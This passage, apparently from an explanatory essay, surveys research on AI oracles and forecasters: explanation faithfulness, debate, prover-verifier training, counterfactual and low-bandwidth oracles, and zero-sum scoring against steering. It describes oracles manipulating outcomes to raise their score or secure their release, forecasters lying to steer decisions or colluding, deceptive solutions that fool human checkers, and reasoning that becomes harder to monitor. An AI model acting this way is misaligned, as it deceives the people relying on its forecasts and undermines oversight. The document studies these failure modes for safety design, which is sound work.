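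GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 13.5% of pairs of opposite questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget on 0.04%. These models are now old, and the low rates for the better ones are encouraging. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the contradictions, that different wording leads a model to recall different facts. But the test takes so little effort that any user can copy it. A city that asks an oracle whether its tunnel will open on time can ask in a separate session whether the tunnel will open late.

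### What explanations are good for

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations help an observer predict what it will do in similar cases, as they should if they describe how the model really decides. They gave 18 models short profiles, such as one of a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a decision and an explanation. Five other models then predicted the original model's decision on a slightly different profile, both with and without the explanation.

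The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if observers predict 80% of decisions correctly without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, or 30%. Across the 18 models, this reduction ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same decisions by other models, even stronger ones. This is evidence against Sarkar's strongest claim. An explanation can contain information that an outsider lacks even if it isn't a record of the computation.

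Still, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight and kill four men or making it swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Somebody who relied on that principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

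Explanations are therefore a useful but unreliable guide to a model's future behaviour. They may also become less useful as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model was less monitorable, meaning its written reasoning gives overseers less help in noticing misbehaviour.

None of these experiments involved an oracle that steered events to improve its score. In a comparable test, researchers might tell a forecaster in one run that its answer will be published and in another that nobody will read it. But a changed answer would not prove manipulation, because an honest forecaster also has to allow for readers' reactions. The researchers would have to compare the published forecast with what then happened, and check whether the forecaster's reasoning mentioned any exaggeration.

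### Can a second AI catch what people miss?

An AI checker can examine 37 claims in seconds, but it can also be fooled. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), four models evaluated sources, some of which contained impossible statistics. The models responded to these almost exactly as they did to sources with valid statistics, and reasoning step by step first did not help. They were influenced instead by whether the text sounded methodologically careful. A checker like this might approve a justification for the same bad reasons as a hurried human reader.

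Checking a suspicious step in isolation may work better. Arcuschin and colleagues found models that made illogical leaps in hard mathematics problems and presented the results as rigorous. When the researchers showed the same model such a step in a separate session, it classified the step as illogical, so it could find the flaw but had not done so while writing the solution.

Debate is meant to make an AI use that ability. Two AI systems defend different answers to the same question. They take turns making their own case and attacking the other's, and a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. If developers also use debate for training, they reward the winner. Proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so that honest arguments win more often.

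The best-known results are from 2024. Khan and colleagues reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The questions were about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not, and a program checked whether each quotation was genuine. Later that year, Kenton and colleagues found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that debate still helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When both had the same information, as with mathematics questions, the results were mixed. Debate seems to work best when the judge lacks a fact that one side can produce and the judge can verify.

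More recent evidence supports the idea behind debate but doesn't show how accurate its verdicts would be. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured what models believed about subjective questions, then had them argue. They were more persuasive when defending what they believed, which the paper presents as support for the view that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. However, subjective questions have no agreed right answer, so the result cannot show that judges reached the truth. A model can also sincerely hold a false belief, and the paper leaves open whether the pattern would persist in highly capable AI.

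Debate does not help with a self-fulfilling forecast. If two debaters defended the newspaper's two possible forecasts of a bank run, neither would have a lie to expose, since either forecast would come true. The judge would be choosing the bank's future while apparently assessing evidence. (Scoring several forecasters against each other for accuracy is a different use of competition, meant to remove the reward for influence rather than expose it.)

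The other main proposal trains a system to write solutions that a weaker one can check. The stronger model is called the prover and the weaker one the verifier. Training alternates between them:

1. The prover writes some solutions that are correct and some that are wrong but meant to look correct.
2. The developers, who know the right answers, train the verifier to tell the two kinds apart.
3. They then reward the prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepts and, when it is playing the deceiver, for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
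4. They repeat the process with the improved models.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems. The verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time became better at checking the honest solutions. However, training for legibility limited the prover's gain in accuracy to about half that of a model trained for correctness alone. The same people also became worse at spotting errors in the deceptive solutions. The training had made the model better at producing these solutions, which fooled people even though the verifier had improved.

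The method also needs many problems whose answers the developers already know. Arithmetic provides these, but developers would not know the answers to most questions people would want to ask an oracle. A verifier trained on school mathematics might not recognise a bad argument about a dam, and the developers could not easily test whether it did, because they would need to know which arguments about dams were bad.

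### Which questions benefit from a justification?

Justifications are most useful when they direct the reader to something the oracle does not control. An engineer can run a program that an oracle has corrected, check a quotation against the original document, or inspect the gauge that supposedly shows a leak in a dam. As long as the engineer acts only on what the check has confirmed, it doesn't matter if the explanation is persuasive or leaves out how the oracle found the answer. Debate and trained verifiers also get their best results on questions of this kind, where a quotation or a calculation can settle part of the dispute.

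A model's explanations are moderately useful for repeated decisions. A hospital that uses a model to sort thousands of patients can learn from its explanations which features tend to matter, and can test this by changing one feature at a time. The occasional misleading explanation will then show up as a failed prediction. For a one-off decision, such as whether to evacuate a valley, there is no series of cases in which to notice a misleading explanation.

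A justification is least useful when the question is a one-off and the reader can't check the supporting claims. It may help a little if the answer is right, but the experiments with headlines suggest that a wrong answer misleads readers more when it comes with a justification. The reader might do better to ask the oracle for a short answer and a list of tests that could prove it wrong, and to read the argument only after seeing the results.

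Even a perfect check of the reasons is not enough for self-fulfilling forecasts, such as the bank run forecast, because the reasons can all be true whichever forecast the oracle picks.

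## Can the reward for influence be removed?

Some researchers have tried to change an oracle's reward, rather than check its reasons, so that it gains nothing by influencing what it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs. A counterfactual oracle earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads, and a low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of permitted answers. Other researchers ask the oracle for a separate forecast for each action people might take.

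Armstrong and O'Rourke make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and cares only about its reward. At least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and it would then collect the maximum reward. They reason that a design safe under these assumptions will also be safe for weaker systems.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle works as follows:

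1. The oracle gives an answer, o, to a question about some quantity F, such as a company's profit next year.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure event, E, and give it a small probability.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until the value of F is known, and grades the answer with a proper scoring rule, S.

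The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not. The oracle's expected reward is the chance of an erasure multiplied by its average score when one happens. It can't change the chance of an erasure, and after an erasure F cannot depend on o, because nobody has seen o. Proper scoring rules need exactly this condition. The best report is E(F | E), the average value of F given that an erasure has happened.

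For example, suppose that S is minus the squared error and that, after an erasure, F has mean m and variance v. The expected score is then −(o − m)² − v. An oracle with readers could improve its score by making F less variable. The counterfactual oracle can change only the first term, so it does best by reporting m.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the design as a coin toss between "read mode", in which the answer affects only the world, and "reward mode", in which it affects only the reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the same idea with two copies of the world and a reward that depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer. In both diagrams, no path leads from the answer through the world to the reward.

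The answer can be any length. People can also ask many questions at once and add up the scores, because an unread answer to one question cannot affect the outcome of another.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the oracle's forecasts, the companies earned profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people saw the forecast for a company, it earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people saw a forecast of 6.

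The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its only input was which company the question was about, and it learned only from erasures. Its error fell to zero on unread answers but not on the answers people read, because it kept predicting what would have happened if they had not read them.

Under the formula, every company earns 1.3 times its forecast, so the remaining average squared error should settle at about 19, equivalent to missing by 4.4 units of profit. A forecast adjusted for its own effect would have had no error. For the company that would otherwise earn 6, this forecast is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

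The experiment illustrates what a network learns from the reward, but it does not test whether the reward would restrain an oracle that chose its forecasts for their effect. This network had no model of investors and did not search for the answer with the best score. If Armstrong and O'Rourke had trained it by gradient descent on the published results, treating each profit as fixed, its forecasts would have moved towards 10.5 without the network choosing any of them for its effect.

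### When an unread forecast is useful

The counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody published a forecast, but people usually want to know what will actually happen. Suppose the first fuel town has a 40% chance of a shortage when no forecast is published. The oracle forecasts 40%, the town publishes this, and drivers' reactions raise the true chance to 50%. The forecast has made a shortage more likely, even though the oracle had no incentive to cause one.

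For warnings, it is often right to ask what will happen if nobody acts on the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out to be false because somebody acted on them. A health department wants to know how many people will fall ill if it does nothing. If the answer is 5,000 and the department prevents most of those cases, the forecast was useful even though it didn't come true. But if a railway wants to know how many passengers will come after it publishes a crowding forecast, it has to allow for those who change their plans because of it.

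Erasing an answer also doesn't quite recreate a world without an oracle, because people know that they asked a question and received no answer, and they may react to that. If a bank's directors normally publish the oracle's forecast every Friday, a Friday without one could alarm depositors. The oracle would then correctly predict a run that happens only when its answer is erased.

### The cost of real erasures

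The erasures have to actually happen, so the people who asked those questions don't get answers. If one question in a thousand ends in an erasure, collecting 10,000 graded answers takes about ten million questions. More frequent erasures speed up learning but withhold more answers.

Some questions also require people to act on an answer they haven't seen. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. Unless doctors test the treatment after an erasure, the automatic system can't grade the answer. That system must also be impossible to manipulate, since it is the only thing the oracle still has a reason to influence.

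Random erasure is hard to apply to important questions. A government that asks whether a dam will hold is unlikely to let a random device hide the reply. But if the oracle could tell that an erasure was impossible, its reward would be zero whatever it said. It would then have no reason to manipulate anyone, but also no reason to give the accurate answer the government needs. Erasures therefore have to be possible for urgent questions too, and the oracle must be unable to predict them.

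*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model that the system uses to choose its answer. People can then read every real answer. But the planning world must correctly represent how events would unfold without the forecast, and if people always read the forecasts, they never collect direct evidence of that.

### Why nobody may ask again

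Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking another oracle the same question after an erasure, though that is the obvious next step. If people will read the second oracle's answer, the first oracle is no longer predicting a world without forecasts. Its best report is E(F | E₁), which includes the second oracle's influence, but people wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value if both answers went unread.

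In the fuel town, this can undo the whole design. Suppose the council always responds to an erasure by asking an identical oracle the same question and publishing its forecast. Each oracle then earns its reward in a world where the town has almost certainly read a forecast just like its own. The only correct forecast in that world is very close to 60%, the fixed point. For the bank with fixed points at 10% and 90%, either forecast could again make itself true.

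On the forum page *Oracle paper*, a reader suggested making the oracle assume that people will ignore all its future answers as well as the current one, so that they could safely ask again. Armstrong replied that this would base every answer on an extremely unlikely event, in which the person asking would probably behave very strangely out of frustration. If each answer has a 1% chance of being erased, the chance that ten in a row are erased is 1 in 10^20. He preferred to make erasures rarer and keep the ban on asking again.

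Another reader asked what would stop an oracle from giving the same manipulative answer every time until somebody read it. Armstrong answered that the reward is episodic, and that when people are going to read an answer, the episode ends before they read it. The reader objected that this assumes a well-behaved AI. Armstrong replied that the designers choose the reward and can train the oracle in separate episodes. Designers can make the reward episodic, but this does not guarantee that a trained network's goals will be limited to the current episode.

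A third objection on the page applies even to an oracle that does. It might reason that others like it have faced the same choice, and that if it gives a manipulative answer, they probably did too. One of them may then already be free and about to release the rest. The answer would not cause the oracle's release, but it would be evidence that release was coming. People who took only box B in the Newcomb experiments may have reasoned similarly. Ending the episode early does not remove this motive, because the release could come just before shutdown.

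### Choosing from a short list

The designers of a low-bandwidth oracle write a list of permitted answers and leave out any that might lead to its release. If they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message, they can permit every shorter message. The oracle's answers are never hidden. Its reward must be episodic, as with the counterfactual oracle.

For example, the list might name 26 companies, and the question might be which one's shares will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

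R = (number of companies − rank of the chosen company) / (number of companies − 1).

The oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer, 0.8 for naming the sixth best and 0 for naming the worst.

An oracle's answer may change which answer is correct, because people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same as it would have been if the oracle had said nothing. Suppose the oracle is asked which company's shares will rise most next week. Without its answer, company A would rise by 10%, company B by 6%, and every other company by less. If the oracle's recommendation adds two percentage points to a company's rise, B reaches only 8% when the oracle names it, so A is the right answer either way. If a recommendation adds five points, B reaches 11% when named and overtakes A. The oracle can then earn the full reward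 by naming either company, because its answer determines which of them rises most.

People can check this condition only if they know roughly how strongly investors will react. They also have to ensure that no answer on the list could be self-fulfilling, including answers that look very unlikely. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where an answer becomes likely merely because the oracle has given it.

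A short list therefore limits the damage an oracle can do with its wording, but it doesn't remove the reward for influence. If the oracle in the first fuel town could announce only 40%, 60% or 80%, it would choose 80%, because that forecast has an average logarithmic score of −0.639, compared with −0.673 for the honest 60%.

The design does allow some questions that have no recorded answer. Suppose a foundation wants to know which of several research projects to fund. It could fund the oracle's choice along with another picked at random, and later reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that this comparison can be entirely subjective. Ideally, the judges wouldn't know which project the oracle picked, since its recommendation might influence them.

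### How two safe answers can make a dangerous one

Designers who can't tell how long a message must be to be dangerous may choose a very short limit and then want to combine several answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a limit of 5 bits, which allows 32 different messages, and a question with 1,024 possible answers. Designers might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. They consider each oracle's 32 possible messages safe, but the two oracles together can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, which the designers have not checked.

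If the designers can grade the two oracles only after combining their answers, each oracle can supply half of a message that would get both of them released. The oracles do not need to communicate, as long as each can work out what the other will send.

The first oracle has no reason to collude with the second if its answer is graded before the second one runs. Suppose a laboratory wants to know which of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and the first oracle narrows the choice to 32. The laboratory can test a mixture of all 32, reward the first oracle if the mixture kills the bacterium, and shut it down before the second oracle chooses among them. The second oracle then can't affect the first one's reward. Many questions can't be split like this, because part of the answer can't be graded by itself. Half of a sentence, for example, may be neither true nor false.

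### A forecast for each action

A forecast usually affects an outcome by changing what people do. If people ask what would happen under each action they could take, the forecast may influence which action they choose, but it should not change the result of that action.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, illustrate this with Covid-19. Suppose a government orders social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and that distancing always prevents the outbreak. No single forecast is correct, because a high one leads to distancing and no outbreak, while a low one leads to no distancing and an outbreak. But a pair of forecasts, 100% without distancing and 0% with it, is correct whatever the government does.

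This works only if the forecast can't affect the outcome in any other way. If a frightening forecast also kept people at home before the government acted, the chance of an outbreak without distancing would again depend on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that researchers who know only which variables may influence which others can guarantee a correct forecast only if the forecast has no such additional effect on the outcome.

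Conditional forecasts could also help the newspaper with the bank. Its editors could treat publication as their own action and ask privately how likely a run would be if they published 10%, 90% or nothing. They could then choose 10% because they want the bank to survive, rather than leave the choice to whatever breaks a tie between two scores. However, the formula for that example implies that publishing a false forecast of 0% would reduce the chance of a run to about 8%, so the editors would be tempted to steer the outcome themselves.

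### Why a single forecaster still has a reason to lie

The oracle may have no reason to report a correct set of conditional forecasts, even if one exists. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified the problem in 2010, and Hudson retells their example, in which two actions lead to a wanted outcome with probabilities of 50% and 25%. Suppose the actions are treatments A and B, the wanted outcome is recovery, and the hospital always chooses the treatment with the better forecast. The oracle earns a logarithmic score for its forecast about the chosen treatment.

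| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Treatment chosen | Average score | Patients who recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 25% (honest) | A | −0.693 | 50% |
| 20% (false) | 25% (honest) | B | −0.562 | 25% |

The oracle understates the chance of recovery under A, so the hospital chooses B, whose results are easier to predict. Its forecast for B is accurate, and nobody tests its forecast for A because no patient receives A. A hospital that examined the record would find the oracle perfectly calibrated, even though only half as many patients recovered as could have.

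The same thing happens in Hudson's intensive care example, where patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. Honest forecasts score −0.325 on average without extra care and −0.500 with it. An oracle that maximises its score will therefore claim that extra care makes death even more likely.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this for a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast. A rule is symmetric if it treats all outcomes alike, so its designers don't have to specify which ones are good. Boeken and colleagues add that the problem is worse if people may choose in any way. For example, if people picked the less predictable action whenever the forecasts were nearly correct, an oracle would score better by giving a false forecast even for the action that people take.

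### Three ways to pay one forecaster for honesty

One response is to give up symmetry and reward the oracle for good results. If the hospital gives the oracle one point for each recovery, the oracle scores highest when the hospital chooses A. Boeken and colleagues show how to add a reward for accuracy that is too small to change the recommendation. Suppose the hospital knows that the two treatments' recovery rates differ by more than 20 percentage points. It can then add 0.2 times an accuracy score from 0 to 1. If that score is 1 minus the squared error, an honest oracle earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 on average, while an oracle that tells the lie about A earns about 0.41.

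This gives the hospital the right treatment and an honest forecast for it, but the oracle now gains from whatever the hospital records as a recovery. In *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson warns that a system rewarded for how satisfied its user reports being may bribe or threaten the user into reporting more satisfaction. The designers would also have to put a value on every outcome, and avoiding that was one of the main attractions of an oracle.

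Another possibility is to try every action sometimes. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that forecasters will be honest if every action has some chance of being taken and their score is divided by the chance of the action that was taken. If the hospital gives one treatment to 90% of patients and the other to 10%, it divides the scores by 0.9 and 0.1. The forecaster's average reward is then the sum of its average scores for the two treatments, however often each is used. It earns −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255 if it is honest and −0.916 − 0.562 = −1.478 if it tells the lie about A.

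Hospitals run randomised trials, but nobody should randomly release a dangerous virus to check a forecast about it. Making such actions extremely rare doesn't help in training, because developers would need an enormous number of examples before one occurred. People would also have to be willing to carry out the action when it was randomly chosen.

The last approach removes the reward for predictability directly. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is f, the average Brier penalty is

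(p − f)² + p(1 − p).

The first term measures the forecaster's error, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Boeken and colleagues propose penalizing the forecaster only for the first. In the fuel town, the honest forecast of 60% would then have a penalty of zero, while 100%, the best report under the ordinary Brier score, would have a penalty of 0.04.

Designers don't know p, but they can estimate the error from repeated outcomes. If n towns receive the same forecast and a fraction r of them run dry, the estimate is

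(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in r, so the estimate is right on average for any n of at least 2. The method works well for forecasts about many similar patients or towns, but it can't work for a question about a single economy, which produces only one outcome. It also needs a correct forecast to exist. If the intensive care unit asked for only one forecast of each patient's chance of dying, the best report would still be the harmful 70%.

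### Hudson's competing forecasters

Hudson keeps the symmetric scoring rule and adds a second forecaster. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the other's, so the two scores always add up to zero. If one forecaster steers the hospital towards a more predictable treatment, the other's accuracy improves as well, and the gain cancels out. Making the world less predictable wouldn't raise its score either. With more than two forecasters, each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average of the others'.

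The hospital also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, it uses the more favourable forecast for each treatment and then picks the treatment that looks best. Suppose both forecasters honestly give B a 25% chance of success, and consider what they might say about A.

| First forecaster on A | Second forecaster on A | Treatment chosen | First one's score | Second one's score |
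|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | A | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| 20% | 20% | B | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster loses if it is the only one to lie. If both lie, the hospital chooses B, but neither forecaster gains, and either could earn 0.223 by switching to the truth. Both lying is therefore not an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium neither forecaster could do better by changing only its own report.

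The first forecaster also loses by exaggerating. If it claims that B has an 80% chance of success, the hospital chooses B and only a quarter of the patients recover. The first forecaster then scores −1.263 for accuracy and its honest rival scores −0.562, so the first forecaster loses by about 0.70.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities, and every forecaster is honest about that action. Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with these properties must have this zero-sum form. Hudson infers that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

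In the intensive care unit, the forecasters would report both chances honestly, and the patients would receive the extra care. For actions that nobody takes, the forecasters have no incentive to lie, but they have only a weak incentive to be accurate. If the error about such an action is large enough, a rival can profit by getting the hospital to choose it. If the hospital is willing to choose at random among several acceptable treatments, it can get honest forecasts for all of them without using an unacceptable one.

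Believing the more favourable forecast ensures that a single honest forecaster can get a good action tested. Averaging the forecasts also works if there are only two forecasters and the hospital's preferences are consistent in the way standard decision theory requires, but it can fail with larger groups. Suppose ten forecasters all say 10% for A and 25% for B. One forecaster acting alone could raise the average for A to at most 19% and lower the average for B to no less than 22.5%, so the hospital would still choose B. Hudson shows that averaging works again if groups of forecasters can coordinate, because together they can expose the error and profit from it.

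The method can be practical even when there are many possible actions. The decision-maker can divide the actions into two halves, ask for a forecast for each, and keep the half with the better forecast. For 1,024 actions, this takes ten comparisons. But the actions must be specific enough. In Hudson's example, a person choosing a restaurant asks how much they would enjoy each one without specifying a dish. A forecaster that predicts a disappointing lunch could lead them to order something cheap, which would make the forecast come true.

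### What happened in Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the probability of each outcome after each action. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually chose the action with the best forecast. To make steering easy to learn, the training program adjusted the forecaster based partly on how each forecast would change the decision.

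Without any safeguard, the forecaster learned to steer the decision-maker's choices. It became the most accurate of all the versions about the actions the decision-maker took, but its accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. The steering reinforced itself, because the worse the forecast for an action was, the more the forecaster gained by ensuring that the decision-maker didn't take it.

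Hudson compared this with two zero-sum versions. In one, the forecaster competed against an exact copy of itself. In the other, the program randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts. Both versions kept getting more accurate over all the actions and led to better decisions. The differences from the unprotected forecaster were statistically significant.

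In a second experiment, Hudson tried to correct a forecaster that had already learned to steer, using each zero-sum version and, separately, removing the reward for steering, as training on historical data would. Competing against an exact copy worked about as well as removing the reward. Competition between slightly different forecasts worked faster and further than removing the reward, though its advantage over the exact copy was not statistically significant. Hudson suggests a different reason for this advantage in each version of the paper. In the earlier version, the suggested reason is that the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions. In the later version, it is that small disagreements give the more accurate forecaster a reason to get a neglected action chosen.

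The results held when Hudson used more forecasters, the Brier score or averaged forecasts. They are good evidence that the mathematics still holds under ordinary neural-network training. They are weaker evidence about real advisers, because the decision-maker was a formula and the competing forecasts came from the same network. When a forecaster competes against an exact copy of itself, the reward for steering cancels by construction, so that version was almost certain to remove it.

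### When the forecasters know different things

The theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson gives the example of a forecaster that knows nothing and calls every outcome equally likely. Its accuracy is the same whatever happens, so subtracting it no longer cancels the other forecaster's gain from steering.

Suppose the ignorant forecaster says 50% for both treatments and the hospital averages the forecasts. If the informed forecaster is honest, the averages are 50% for A and 37.5% for B, so the hospital chooses A and both forecasters score zero. If it instead says 20% for A, the average for A falls to 35% and the hospital chooses B, so half as many patients recover. By lying, the informed forecaster beats its rival by −0.562 − (−0.693) = 0.131.

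Less extreme differences in knowledge could have a similar effect. A forecaster that knows more about B than its rival will gain if the hospital chooses B. Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would handle private information and became sceptical that one exists, partly because the hospital's choice gives each forecaster evidence about what the others reported. Each forecaster therefore has an incentive to report the probability of recovery given that the hospital chose the treatment, which may differ from its original belief.

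If the forecasters are copies of one model, they have the same knowledge, but each copy must treat the other's forecast as fixed. If a copy instead reasons that the other will make the same forecast it does, it expects a score of zero whatever it forecasts and has no incentive to be honest. Hudson considers it an open problem to ensure that models reason in the required way. Separately trained models of similar ability might know nearly the same things, which would make steering harder and less rewarding, but Hudson calls this a stopgap and doubts that it would work for very powerful models.

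Collusion cannot raise both forecasters' scores, since the scores always add up to zero. But a comment on Hudson's post points out that forecasters may also have preferences about the world. If both wanted the hospital to choose B, they could both say 20% for A and score the same as if they had been honest. Each could gain 0.223 by betraying the other, so the arrangement would last only if they cared more about the treatment than about the score, or could rely on each other, which two copies of the same model might find easy.

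The forecasters must also be able to act only by forecasting. Another comment imagines a forecaster that predicts the favourite in an election will lose, then bribes the favourite to withdraw. It gains an advantage over its rivals because only it knew about the bribe. Hudson agrees that the method would not prevent this, and relies on the fact that a predictive model can by default only predict.

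A model trained only on historical data may still start using its predictions to steer outcomes once those predictions have effects. Hudson suggests adding practice cases to the training, in which simple AI systems make decisions that the model could try to influence. However, the model might learn to be honest only in such exercises.

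## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in outcomes?

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to train a predictor without giving it any incentive to steer outcomes. He leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit that calls its design the Scientist AI. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he blamed the danger of earlier oracle proposals on reinforcement learning. An oracle rewarded for all its future predictions could gain by lying now to get more computing power later, or by making the world simpler and so easier to predict. In his most extreme example, it simplifies the world by getting humans to kill each other.

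The Scientist AI learns only to explain existing data. This is not new by itself, since most forecasting models of 2025 and 2026 also train on questions with known outcomes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al., June 2026, revised July 2026) adds rules for what else may influence training, a procedure for publishing answers that affect events, and a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident.

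### Recording who said what

Ordinary language models begin by learning to continue human text. Bengio thinks they pick up human drives in this way, such as self-preservation, along with human knowledge. The Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but a program would first sort it into two kinds of record:

- A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computer program, or a proven theorem.
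- A communication act records that a particular source said something, with details such as the date and place of publication.

Anything that doesn't clearly belong to the first kind goes into the second. For example, the Flat Earth Society has claimed that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The record that it made this claim is true, although the claim is false. The Predictor, the network at the centre of the design, has to explain why the society said this, and its possible explanations must include that the claim is true.

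Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Predictor initially gives a 50% probability that the product is safe, and that 95% of companies with safe products and 90% of those with unsafe ones would call their product safe. The company's statement then raises the probability only to 51%. If an independent laboratory that approves 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones also approves this one, the probability rises to 91%. An ordinary language model may also learn to distrust advertising, but people can use the label for facts to ask the Predictor whether the product is safe, rather than what somebody would say about it.

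The weak point is that the factual records come mostly from mathematics, computing and science. The Predictor must generalize the label to questions about politics or people's intentions, where its training data contains little except claims. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that if this failed, the Predictor would give uncertain answers. It might also confidently answer a different question, such as what most experts would say. Bengio and colleagues expect that having to stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictory sources will prevent this, but they treat it as an assumption that still needs testing.

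### Training towards a fixed target

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior. To calculate one, a forecaster gives each possible explanation a starting probability, called a prior, then raises or lowers it according to how well that explanation fits the data. Here the explanations are models of what causes what, and the prior favours shorter ones. Bengio and colleagues write D_n for a fixed dataset of n records and P_n for the resulting posterior. Nobody can calculate P_n exactly, so a neural network, Q, learns to approximate it. Its training loss, J, is zero if Q agrees with P_n on every question and positive otherwise.

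Once the data, the prior and the question are fixed, P_n gives only one answer, and publishing that answer cannot change the target. The oracle in the first fuel town announced 82% because making a shortage more likely improved its score. J does not reward this. An honest Predictor reports what its evidence supports, which may still be wrong if the data are misleading.

Q may also be more confident than its evidence justifies. With a tolerance of 10%, Bengio and colleagues count it as a failure if Q assigns a statement a probability above 95% when P_n assigns it less than 90%, or below 5% when P_n assigns it more than 10%. They prove that such failures become arbitrarily rare as computation increases, but the proof assumes that Q converges to P_n and doesn't establish how much computation is enough.

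### What consequence-invariant training forbids

In consequence-invariant training, no update or selection depends on what the system's deployed predictions cause. This requirement covers the loss, the rule for adjusting the network and the choice between saved versions. Developers could not, for example, run ten versions in ten towns and keep the one with the best results. The Predictor may still learn how people react to its answers, such as that a forecast of 82% sends drivers to the filling stations, as long as it is not rewarded for causing those reactions.

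Bengio and colleagues also define the idea as a mathematical symmetry. For example, suppose heads and tails were swapped in every future coin toss while the past stayed the same. Neutral training would treat a predictor and its swapped version alike, but a reward for bringing about heads would not.

They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. A published forecast can set the chance of an upward move anywhere between 25% and 75%. A predictor that treats up and down alike cannot steer the number to +10, because it would have to steer it equally strongly towards −10. It could still steer the number towards zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged.

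The same symmetry permits another kind of steering. The predictor could announce a 75% chance of an upward move whenever the number is above zero and 25% whenever it is below. This treats both directions alike and makes almost every step easier to predict, so a reward for accuracy encourages it. Designers therefore cannot detect it by swapping up and down, and would have to rely on other symmetries or on the ban on rewarding consequences. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many useful symmetries a realistic system would have, and they leave the exact relationship between the ban and the mathematical definition to future work.

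### Withholding answers that raise the chance of harm

Separate software, called the scaffold, controls what is published. It queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is published and the probability if nothing is. A guardrail then withholds the answer if the difference is too large. Bengio and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds, which for a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).

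Suppose the harm has a 1% chance if the scaffold publishes nothing, and the threshold is an increase of 0.5 in the log-odds. The guardrail lets through an answer that would raise the chance to 1.5%, which adds 0.41 to the log-odds, but withholds one that would raise it to 2%, which adds 0.70.

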